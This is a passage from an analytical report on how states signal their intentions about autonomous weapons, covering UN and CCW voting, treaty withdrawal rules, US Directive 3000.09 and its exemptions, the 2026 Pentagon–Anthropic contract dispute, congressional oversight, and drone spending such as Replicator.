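These figures are not strictly comparable because some of the 163 do not belong to the CCW and campaigners compiled several of the other counts. The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for the draft grew from 42 states to over 70 in a year. According to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026),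 66 of those states were CCW members.

A vote for treaty negotiations may look sincere but carry little risk for the government casting it. Suppose a government would lose 10 if a treaty stopped it from using autonomous weapons, and voting for negotiations earns it goodwill worth 1. If it thinks the talks have only a 5% chance of producing a treaty it could not avoid joining, its expected loss is 0.5, so it votes yes. At 50%, the expected loss would be 5, and it would vote no. By making a treaty unlikely, Russia and the United States have reduced the risk to other governments of supporting one.

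Opposition is more informative because governments give something up when they object. Russia accepted embarrassing isolation to keep one verb out of a document, so it presumably does dislike binding limits. This is consistent with its delegate's September remarks about the "big advantages" of these weapons and with reports of its V2U drones in Ukraine. But neither a veto nor a refusal to sign a pledge shows a government's motive.

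Fear that rivals would cheat undetected is a more plausible motive for the United States than for Russia, since the Pentagon already has a detailed policy and many lawyers who would make it comply. But the United States argued in its working paper that new limits were unnecessary. In 2023 it voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, and Israel abstained. By October 2026 both were voting against such resolutions. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so some of the change in voting may reflect a more demanding text.

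Israel has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. It makes and exports the Harpy, a loitering munition that a ban could cover if it defined autonomous weapons broadly. Rivals therefore expect Israel to oppose a ban, so its opposition should hardly change their beliefs about its intentions.

### China's ban on use

On 13 April 2018, China's delegation told the CCW experts that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban would cover use only. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a competition to test fully autonomous drone swarms. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) compared the two announcements and concluded that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

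A sceptic could add that a ban on use requires no sacrifice in peacetime and lets a government build everything it would need to break the ban on the first day of a war. China had also given the experts a very narrow definition that month, covering only weapons that could not be switched off and could learn beyond human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China was offering to give up something it was unlikely to build. It could also hope that the proposal would embarrass the United States, which opposed a ban.

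A more charitable reading is that China's offer was sincere. Bans on use alone have a precedent. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and many members kept stocks so that they could retaliate. A government that expects its rivals to develop autonomous swarms has reason to study them even if it would prefer that nobody used them. The shared date may also be a coincidence, since foreign ministries and air forces do not always coordinate their schedules. And China said openly that its offer covered "use only", words that a government trying to deceive others might have left out.

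We would expect the same behaviour under either reading, so the events of that day don't show which is right. Evidence that China was willing to give something up would help, such as a broader definition of autonomous weapons that covered ones it was actually developing, or an offer to accept inspections, but the 2018 proposal included neither.

China's position since then has been unclear. In September 2026 its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which could mean either a treaty or a voluntary guide. In October it abstained, siding with neither camp. Because Russia and the United States were ready to block a treaty, China did not need to oppose one openly, and it is impossible to tell whether it would have done so if they had dropped their opposition.

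### How quickly a state can leave

Even if the northern government ratified a treaty, the southern government would want to know how easily the north could withdraw, and recent withdrawals from the mine ban treaty are discouraging.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. All five had left by the end of February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined and had laid mines across much of Ukraine.

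These governments appear to have joined intending to comply. Finland destroyed about a million mines after ratifying in 2012. Their estimate of the danger from a neighboring state later rose, which makes this a type shift. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure wherever a member bordered a well-armed state that had stayed out.

The withdrawal rules of the two treaties differ in ways that matter for a new protocol.

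| | CCW | Mine ban |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawal takes effect | One year | Six months |
| If the departing state is at war when the notice ends | It remains bound until the war or occupation is over, and until it has finished releasing and repatriating protected people | It remains bound until the war is over |
| In a war against a state that has not joined | Members owe the rules to each other, and to an outsider only if it accepts and applies them | Members must obey "under any circumstances" |

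As the last row shows, a CCW protocol would not normally restrict northern boats in a fight with the south if only the northern government had joined it. The CCW's longer notice period may obscure this weakness. Northern membership would give the southern government little reassurance until it joined as well.

The usefulness of a notice period depends on how much the other side can do before it ends. If the southern navy in the earlier example needed two years to build its defences, six months' notice would cover a quarter of that time and a year's notice would cover half. Two governments writing their own treaty could agree on two years' notice.

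Wartime clauses apply when a government is most tempted to drop its restraint, but they also give it a reason to withdraw early. A northern government that expects trouble in the strait knows that if fighting starts eleven months after it gives notice under the CCW, it will have to keep to the limits for the whole war. It may therefore withdraw at the first sign of tension, which will alarm the south.

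These clauses also do not always hold. Ukraine was a member of the mine ban treaty when Russia launched its full-scale invasion, so it could not lawfully complete a withdrawal while the war lasted. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for, and other members objected. Few governments wanted to punish a country under attack for defending itself, and they would probably be just as reluctant to punish a small state that switched its drones to autonomous mode while being invaded.

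The mine ban made withdrawal slow and public, which a pledge would not have done. The five departing governments took the question to their parliaments, notified the UN and waited, so Russia could follow the process in the newspapers for most of a year. Even then they had few or no mines to lay, because the treaty had made them destroy their stocks, and they had to buy or manufacture new ones. A state leaving an autonomous weapons treaty might have nothing to rebuild. If the treaty allowed research, the state could write and test the software during the notice period and install it as soon as the obligation ended.

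### A treaty without the great powers

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Governments have done this before. When CCW talks in 1996 produced only partial limits on mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban, and they signed it fourteen months later. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* observes that on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, states were unwilling to settle for an instrument that left some types of these weapons unregulated.

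Negotiations could also go through the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, and the Assembly adopted it by a large majority within a week. Supporters of negotiations on autonomous weapons have 163 votes, more than enough to start them the same way, and they could then write the bans the ICRC wants without Russia's agreement.

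But Russia would not join, and probably neither would the United States or Israel. In September Russia called discussion in any forum other than the CCW counterproductive. Britain's delegate described the CCW as "uniquely suited" to the subject, which suggests that some American allies would hesitate too. 日本時事新聞 describes the problem for Japan: North Korea and Russia voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a treaty without them would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. The Japanese government said in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but that it preferred effective rules that included every major power to binding rules that did not.

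Supporters answer that a treaty can influence states that never join, and there is some evidence for this. The American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, although the United States had not joined the ban, and China acceded to the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 after abstaining in the original vote. American policy on mines has been less steady. President Obama restricted their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

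This influence is likely to be weaker for autonomous weapons. A mine stays in the ground, and doctors, journalists and deminers can identify what it did, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a drone chose its own target. The great powers could also fight more easily without cluster bombs than without drones that keep working when jammed.

Supporters could try to bring in the major powers by writing the treaty so that it takes effect only once those powers ratify it. The nuclear test ban treaty has a similar condition. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and three decades after it opened for signature, it still has not. Such a condition would protect a country like Japan from being bound while the major powers are not, but it would also give holdouts back the veto that supporters had left the CCW to escape.

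If supporters go ahead anyway, who joins will matter more than how many. Joining reveals little about a government with no armed drones and no plans to buy any, but it would reveal much more about Turkey, South Korea or Ukraine, which build armed drones and have dangerous neighbours. All three endorsed the summit text of February 2026, but that text placed no limits on what they could build.

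## Military doctrine, directives and domestic law

The United States has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, yet it publishes more detailed rules about them than most of the treaty's supporters do. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon's leadership issued to its own staff and forces. Foreign governments had no part in writing it and have no right to complain if the Pentagon ignores it. They can still learn about American intentions from it, because the Pentagon wrote it mainly for the people who buy, test and operate American weapons.

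### Why doctrine is harder to fake than a speech

Doctrine is the guidance a military gives its forces on how to fight. Suppose the northern navy publishes a manual under which an operator ashore approves every target. Instructors train crews from it, and the navy buys enough consoles and radios for operators to approve every target. If the navy intends to let its boats choose their own targets in a war, it has trained its sailors for the wrong job. To avoid this, it would have to write a second, secret manual and train some crews from it.

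Secret training involves many people, and any of them could talk. Say the navy teaches the secret procedure to 200 operators, each with a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. If ten technicians can install a hidden firing mode without anyone else knowing, the chance that all ten keep quiet, at the same rate, is about 95%. A rival can therefore learn the most from published doctrine when crews need a lot of practice to use a weapon, and they may need very little for a boat that fires by itself.

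Training to a published standard is also a reducible cost, because a navy that follows the standard gets better operators for its money. In the earlier example, being believed was worth 6 to a restrained government and 16 to an opportunistic one. Suppose a training programme costs 20. A restrained navy recovers 15 of this in better operators, while an opportunistic navy recovers 2 because it will hardly use them. Their net costs are 5 and 18, so only the restrained navy will pay. But if the restrained navy recovered only 10, its net cost would be 10 and it would refuse too.

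Military doctrine is not a credible signal of a government's intentions if it is so flexible that crews can follow it and still do whatever the government wants. How much Directive 3000.09 reveals about US intentions therefore depends on what it would stop the Pentagon from doing.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds more specific conditions to its rule on "appropriate" human judgment. Testers must establish that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot complete an attack within those limits, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. The operator's controls must show clearly what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

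If the northern navy adopted these rules, a boat that lost its link could keep fighting, but only within the hours and patrol area its commander had set. Southern planners would learn more from these limits than from the word "appropriate", because the limits rule out a boat that searches the strait for targets indefinitely.

Most autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Formal development starts only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design.

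| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Tests, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
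| Testing | Plans are in place | Results cover realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |
| Later changes | No specific check | Engineers can reprogramme the weapon quickly, and someone monitors changes in its surroundings and use |

Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially, it needs both reviews again. In principle, this covers software updates that effectively create a different weapon, but Pentagon officials decide which changes are substantial. The requirement for quick reprogramming is sensible for fixing faults, but it also favours the kind of weapon that foreign inspectors would find hardest to check.

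The reviewers are also less independent than the list of titles suggests, because they all work for an administration that can replace them. They can slow a bad proposal and record their objections, but they are unlikely to stop a president who is determined to have the weapon.

The directive bans no class of weapon, and Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that Horowitz told reporters so when the Pentagon issued the 2023 version. Even a weapon that hunts individual people could pass review. According to Just Security, the natural reading is that the American military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and the publication knew of no reports to the contrary in July 2026. That reading goes further than the text, which sets out how officials may authorise such a weapon. The Department has never said directly that it has deployed none.

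### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons can skip the senior reviews, though they still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire at equipment;
- supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
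- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The third exemption matters most in the strait. If the northern navy copied the directive word for word, its boats would normally need both reviews because they can run either autonomously or semi-autonomously. But if the navy described the autonomous mode as a way for the boats to defend themselves while an operator watches, no senior official would have to review it. The exemption for uncrewed vessels isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks, as the one for crewed ships is, so it might apply even when a single southern boat comes too close.

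But an operator must be able to step in, and jamming makes that impossible. Commanders may not use a weapon outside its exempt role without the approval it lacks, so a strict northern admiral would order the boats to stop selecting targets once the link failed. A less strict admiral might argue that it was enough for the navy to have designed the boats for supervision. The southern government could not predict which view would prevail without seeing the navy's internal paperwork.

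In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive either or both of the senior reviews if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it. The human-judgment rule, the testing requirements and the separate duty to carry out legal reviews continue to apply. But a deputy secretary is most likely to sign a waiver when war seems close, which is also when a rival most needs to know whether the reviews are taking place.

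Another gap is that the directive covers only weapons, and software that recommends targets to people may not count as a weapon. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude to help orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the Washington news organisation NOTUS. If pilots flew the missions, the senior reviews would not have covered how the software chose what to suggest.

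### Reviews behind closed doors

Outsiders do not learn which weapons have gone through the reviews. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) refused to comment on the process for any particular weapon. Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. Senator Gallego sent the Pentagon more than half a dozen questions on 12 June and asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending them, he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing.

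Congress as a whole is better informed than a foreign government. Existing law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The reports need not be public, but a legislator who reads something alarming in one can hold a hearing or object to the budget. This may give a rival some reassurance if it thinks American legislators would object.

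When officials talk about the directive, they often make it sound stricter than it is. In 2021 a US Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", although Horowitz and his colleagues had deliberately kept that phrase out of the directive.

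The colonel's mistake is mildly reassuring, although a suspicious government might conclude that American officials exaggerate their restraint. If the people writing requirements for new weapons believed that a person had to authorise each attack, they probably asked for weapons that worked that way. Practice would then have been stricter than policy, at least until someone corrected them.

Applying rules of this kind also costs money, and a government that stops funding them no longer sends much of a signal. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds. The directive makes this office responsible for judging whether the weapons it oversees have been tested realistically. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*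 (2026), from the small website Bureaucracy Times, reports that a congressional audit found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70% understaffed and nearly half of its responsible-AI plan unfinished.

### From a stable policy to an annual review

For more than a decade, the strongest reason to take the US directive on autonomy in weapons systems seriously was that it hardly changed. The Obama administration issued it in 2012, the first Trump administration kept it, and the Biden administration reissued it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official announcement, described its core as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the new version inadequate but agreed that it was not radically different.

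A policy with a 15% chance of reversal each year, like the northern one in the earlier example, would have only a 12% chance of lasting 13 years. The directive's record up to the end of 2025 therefore suggests that its yearly risk was lower, perhaps because it required so little of the administrations that kept it.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on adopting AI faster, in which he called for an "AI-first" force. He also required companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of it. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

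That reading is probably wrong. Hegseth did not reissue the directive in January. In June the President ordered an update to it and a defence official cited it as current policy, and in the summer Liang still described the human-judgment requirement as established. But Human Rights Watch had reason to worry, because the memorandum also created a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. Much of the directive consists of such requirements, so a secretary can weaken it in practice without changing its text.

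The President ordered the new version on 5 June in the White House memorandum NSPM-11, with a deadline of 3 September. Officials must make it consistent with the memorandum's wider aims, which are in tension. These include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also keeping military AI reliable and controllable and commanders accountable for it. The memorandum criticises America's competitors for paying little regard to "appropriate human oversight", but does not state how much oversight American weapons need. It also orders a classified annex on sensitive matters, so foreign readers will see only part of the policy.

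By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may be late, or the Pentagon may have finished it without publishing it. If it is finished, the defence committees should have received notice, but they did not have to make that public. Outsiders cannot tell what a new version would change. The 2023 text is still the best public guide to American policy, but it becomes less reliable the longer the update's status is unknown.

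CSIS points out that the annual reviews put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. If the new cycle raised the chance that an administration weakens the human-judgment rule from 3% to 15% a year, the rule's chance of lasting four years would fall from about 89% to 52%. But if the Pentagon published the result of each review and left the rule in place several times in a row, rivals would have more evidence of restraint than if the directive had never been reviewed.

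Later in June, Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents it had seen, that the Pentagon had also revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how forces choose what to strike. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary from a Russian state news agency, relays that people initiate actions under the current rules, but that the military might move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It adds that faster wars and rivals' progress in AI might even require fully autonomous systems. In the remarks Sputnik quotes, a spokesman for the Joint Chiefs did not dispute the report and said the revision followed years of study.

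The defence official's statement that month that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions does not strictly contradict the documents, because the official was describing the present and the documents concern what might come next. Hegseth's own public statements have mostly been about speed. Together, the statements and documents suggest that American restraint depends on what rivals do. US officials had already said the same about whether to develop such weapons at all.

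Internal documents can be more believable than speeches because they are not written to impress foreigners, though governments sometimes leak them on purpose. In this case, the words also reached Chinese readers in translation, through an agency whose owner benefits if the United States looks dangerous.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The most revealing American signal of 2026 may have been an unintended one, the contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After the January memorandum, the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

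Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run weapons with no person involved, but said such weapons might one day prove important for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, or for illegal surveillance. It objected to a private company deciding how the military carries out lawful operations.

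According to Human Rights Watch, on 27 February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and soon reached an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Liang calls the measures against Anthropic unprecedented for a prominent American technology company.

A Chinese or Russian analyst would notice that the Pentagon gave up a supplier to keep its freedom of action. That sacrifice is stronger evidence of its intentions than a speech, but it fits two motives. The Pentagon may want to use AI in autonomous weapons before long, or it may only object to giving any supplier a veto. NSPM-11 supports the second explanation. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this and the memorandum's other policies. Even a military that intended to keep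 a person in charge of every shot might want those protections.

The analyst should infer little from the refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst starts with a 50% belief that the Pentagon plans to field such weapons soon. Suppose also that the Pentagon would reject Anthropic's limits 95% of the time if it had these plans, and would still reject them 70% of the time without such plans because it dislikes vetoes. The refusal would then raise the analyst's belief to only about 58%.

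Anthropic, a leading American developer, has said that its models are too unreliable to control weapons alone. This makes an American threat to use autonomous weapons a little less believable, at least for weapons that would run on similar models.

The language OpenAI published from the replacement contract bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires the possibility of human judgment, a weaker standard, so the clause may restrict very little. However, the contract cites the January 2023 version of the directive by date, and OpenAI argued that those standards would still apply to its models even if the Pentagon changed its policy. If so, the contract might preserve some of the 2023 rules after the directive changed, but OpenAI would have to be willing to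 enforce it against a customer that had just punished a competitor for insisting on limits.

### A directive or a statute

Hegseth can revise the directive without approval from outside the administration, whereas changing a statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress and usually the President's signature. NOTUS reports that Horowitz was not especially worried about the coming update but thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

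The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something close to this on 10 June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang describes the draft in detail.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same phrase, plus supervision by operators and ways to intervene, stop the weapon or take manual control |
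| Records | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and data | The weapon must keep records of its target-selection data and logic |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | Similar standards, set by law, with the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking them |
| Incidents | Monitoring after fielding | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
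| Who can change it | The Pentagon's leadership | Congress and the President |

The requirement for ways to intervene would tighten the rules. Horowitz's example of a missile that nobody can call off would be much harder to reconcile with a law requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop the weapon. The Pentagon's lawyers might argue that a radio link meets this requirement, even if the enemy is likely to jam it. According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, so it would cover some of the targeting software that the directive leaves out.

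Records and an incident repository would matter most after something had gone wrong. If such a law applied to the northern navy, the northern parliament could demand the sunken boat's last data and ask whether similar boats had misread sharp turns before. A government that blamed the software for an attack it had ordered would need records that supported its claim. The southern government would not have access to the records or the repository, but it could watch how northern legislators reacted to them.

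A statute also lowers the risk from a type shift. Suppose again that each year there is a 15% chance of the northern government wanting to drop human approval, and that parliament would agree in a third of those cases. The yearly risk of losing the rule falls to 5%, and its chance of lasting four years rises from 52% to about 81%. This gain disappears if the same party controls both government and parliament and votes as its leader wishes. The Senate draft began with support from both parties, because the committee's Republican majority accepted a text that came largely from two senior Democrats.

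A rival's lawyers would quickly find weaknesses in the draft. It does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate. Congress passes a new defence bill every year and can amend the last one, and presidents sometimes argue that a law cannot limit their powers as commander-in-chief. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so the bill as a whole is better evidence of how Congress wants the United States to use these weapons than of any reluctance to build them.

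The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is much looser. It tells the Pentagon to update its own policy while taking many of the same issues into account. Congress was still considering the safeguards on 26 October, Price (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*. By early December there was no public report that the Senate's version had become law. The Pentagon has meanwhile prepared to proceed with its planned Autonomous Warfare Command without Congress. If legislators do not authorise the command, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities", according to a memorandum quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

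If the final bill leaves out the requirement to be able to intervene, foreign governments will probably conclude that legislators decided to allow weapons that nobody can stop. They may be wrong, because negotiators drop clauses from defence bills for many reasons, including lack of time. But legislators who propose a limit in public and then abandon it can leave rivals more worried than if they had never raised the subject.

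### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's equivalent of the directive is Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024. It covers all the AI the armed forces use, including software unrelated to weapons, and requires each part of the defence ministry to name a senior officer responsible for using AI properly. Like the American directive, it is an internal rule, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament.

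The British government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but in 2023 it declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt a working definition of them. The United States has defined autonomous weapons precisely but has never made a similar promise. Because Britain has not defined what it has ruled out, a rival trying to predict how a British drone would behave would learn more from JSP 936's requirement for "appropriate human oversight" than from the promise, even though that requirement is loose.

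China publishes far less. Its armed forces adopted a new outline for joint operations in 2020 but did not release the text. Military academies publish strategy textbooks that discuss "intelligentised" warfare, meaning warfare built around AI, but these do not bind commanders. The clearest official statement is a 2022 working paper for the CCW, in which China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable kinds. Its definition of the unacceptable kind closely follows the narrow one China gave in 2018. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. Diplomats wrote the paper, and there is no public evidence that Chinese units train or buy weapons according to it.

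Russia's defence ministry approved a policy on AI weapons in 2022 and described it to the CCW experts. Because Russia wants each state to decide for itself how people control these weapons, the policy does not commit Russian commanders to anything outsiders could test.

This secrecy is weak evidence of bad intentions, because China and Russia keep most of their military doctrine secret and would do so even if it required a person to approve every shot. But it deprives them of a way to reassure others. Analysts can compare what the Pentagon does with what it has told its own staff to do, while for China and Russia they have to work mainly from the weapons themselves.

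## Spending, force structure and weapon design

A government that keeps its doctrine secret still has to build its weapons, test them and pay people to run them. Rivals can follow some of this spending, and the sums are large enough to give some evidence of its plans. But a military that plans to let its weapons choose their own targets needs much of the same equipment as one that plans to keep people in control.

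### Would an opportunist buy it too?

Suppose the northern government wants to back its promise of human approval with money. It could build a test range (a sunk cost), pay for continuing inspections (an instalment cost), or design its boats to work best with an operator (a reducible cost). As before, being believed is worth 6 to a restrained government and 16 to an opportunist, which would also exploit the south's trust. Either type of government will buy a measure if the price, minus the measure's practical value to that government, is less than the value of being believed. The figures below are illustrative.

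| Measure | Price | Use to a restrained navy | Use to an opportunist | Who buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range with jammers and civilian traffic | 12 | 5 | 9 | Only the opportunist |
| Inspections and published reports | 4 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Jam-resistant links and more operator consoles | 20 | 16 | 3 | Only the restrained navy |

The test range backfires because an opportunist needs it more than a restrained navy does. Its net cost is only 3 for the opportunist but 7 for the restrained navy, which is more than the restrained navy would pay to be believed.

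Both types will pay for inspections, so paying doesn't distinguish them. Inspections are useful for what they find, and with a penalty of 20 they must still catch more than half of all violations to deter cheating. The south would also be warned if regular reports stopped, but a navy could change its software the day after a quarterly report and have three months before the next one was due.

Like operator training, the links and consoles work as a signal because an opportunist would hardly use them. CSET lists alternative design principles for AI systems among its reducible costs, and adding this equipment is one way to apply the idea. A restrained navy buys the equipment if the price is below 6 plus what the equipment is worth to it, and an opportunist refuses if the price is above 16 plus what it is worth to the opportunist. Both conditions can hold only if the equipment is worth at least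 10 more to the restrained navy. Few purchases will pass that test, since good radio links are useful to any navy.

Buying cable to steer drones may be some evidence that a government intends to keep humans in control of its weapons. Ukrainian forces went back to steering some drones by wire because of jamming, according to *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. A military that buys thousands of kilometres of cable is paying to keep its operators in control, but it may be doing so only because it lacks good targeting software. In that case, it will drop the cable as soon as the software is ready. The purchase would be much stronger evidence if the country already had the software.

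### Two ways to read a test budget

Testing makes autonomous weapons safer, but it can also put more civilians at risk by making commanders more willing to use them. Suppose early tests show that the northern boats' software mistakes 5% of fishing boats for warships. If autonomous patrols met 200 fishing boats a month, they would attack about ten of them, and no sensible admiral would order such patrols. After two years of better testing, the error rate falls to 0.5%, or about one fishing boat a month. The admiral may now decide that autonomous patrols are acceptable in a war, which would expose fishermen to a danger they didn't face when the software was less accurate.

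A southern analyst who sees the northern test budget double cannot tell whether the navy wants to avoid accidents or make the autonomous mode usable, and it may well want both.

American spending is ambiguous in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) as a Pentagon office that works with US commandos to test and evaluate drones. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that its staff were with companies "testing different systems and orchestration tools for autonomy", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Orchestration tools coordinate many drones at once. Testing them uncovers dangerous faults, but fixing those faults also gives the Pentagon a better swarm.

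Congress mixes the two as well. A text of the annual defence bill dated 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has sections on regional test hubs, test and training corridors for small drones, and "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels. An analyst in Beijing who read those headings together would probably conclude that the corridors were meant to get the drones ready for use.

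What a government tests is more informative than how much it spends. An opportunist needs to know whether its boats hit warships. It has less reason to find out how often a tired operator approves a bad target, how quickly a crew can stop an attack, or whether a boat reliably holds fire when its link fails. Suppose 60% of restrained governments would fund tests of these safeguards, but only 20% of opportunists would. Seeing such tests funded would raise the south's belief in restraint from 50% to 75%. If 70% of restrained governments and 90% of opportunists would fund a general test range, seeing one funded would lower that belief from 50% to about 44%.

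Who runs the tests also matters. The administration that wanted far more money for DAWG also proposed cutting the Pentagon's independent operational test office by two-thirds. A rival could reasonably infer that it cared more about getting drones to work than about having them independently tested. The December bill includes a section on the availability of that office's annual reports, so legislators may not share this preference.

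Publishing trial results can also reveal a weakness. If the northern navy announced that its boats had held fire in 98 of 100 trials without a link, the announcement would reassure the south about accidental attacks but, like an inspection, would also confirm that jamming works.

### Replicator and the price of readiness

Purchases can also support threats, where honest senders usually have the advantage. In August 2023 the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of "attritable" drones, which are cheap enough to lose. Hicks wanted China's leaders to weigh the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day".

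The Pentagon deliberately kept details of Replicator vague, including many of the systems it chose and how it would use them. The Belfer Center defends this secrecy as a way to protect American advantages. But secrecy also weakens deterrence, because Chinese planners cannot be deterred by a capability they do not know about. They may also overestimate what the United States has and build to match it. The Belfer Center expects the programme to worsen the US-China arms race.

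The weapons the Pentagon did reveal were less autonomous than the publicity suggested. One was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operators program its target in advance. The Belfer Center judged that it probably counts as semi-autonomous under the US directive, and that the fully autonomous weapons envisaged for Taiwan's defence were at least five years away. Replicator therefore showed that the United States was preparing to fight with large numbers of cheap drones, but it was much weaker evidence that American commanders would let those drones pick targets.

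Owning fully autonomous weapons would not show that a government is willing to let them decide when to fire. The Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely move against Taiwan, and doubts that a U.S. president would trust such weapons with that decision in a crisis that both sides wanted to keep short of war. It also says China would be hard to convince that commanders had already authorized the weapons to fire on ships crossing a certain line. If Chinese officers thought this was a bluff, they could test it one small step at a time. Buying autonomous weapons may therefore do more to deter an invasion than to deter a blockade.

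Replicator also had trouble delivering. According to *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), a commentary on the defence news site Defense One, the programme's drones had persistent technical problems and cost too much to build in the numbers needed. The Pentagon never obtained software that could command large mixed swarms. The programme had no budget line of its own, so officials repeatedly had to move money from elsewhere, and Congress grew impatient. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and gave its work to DAWG.

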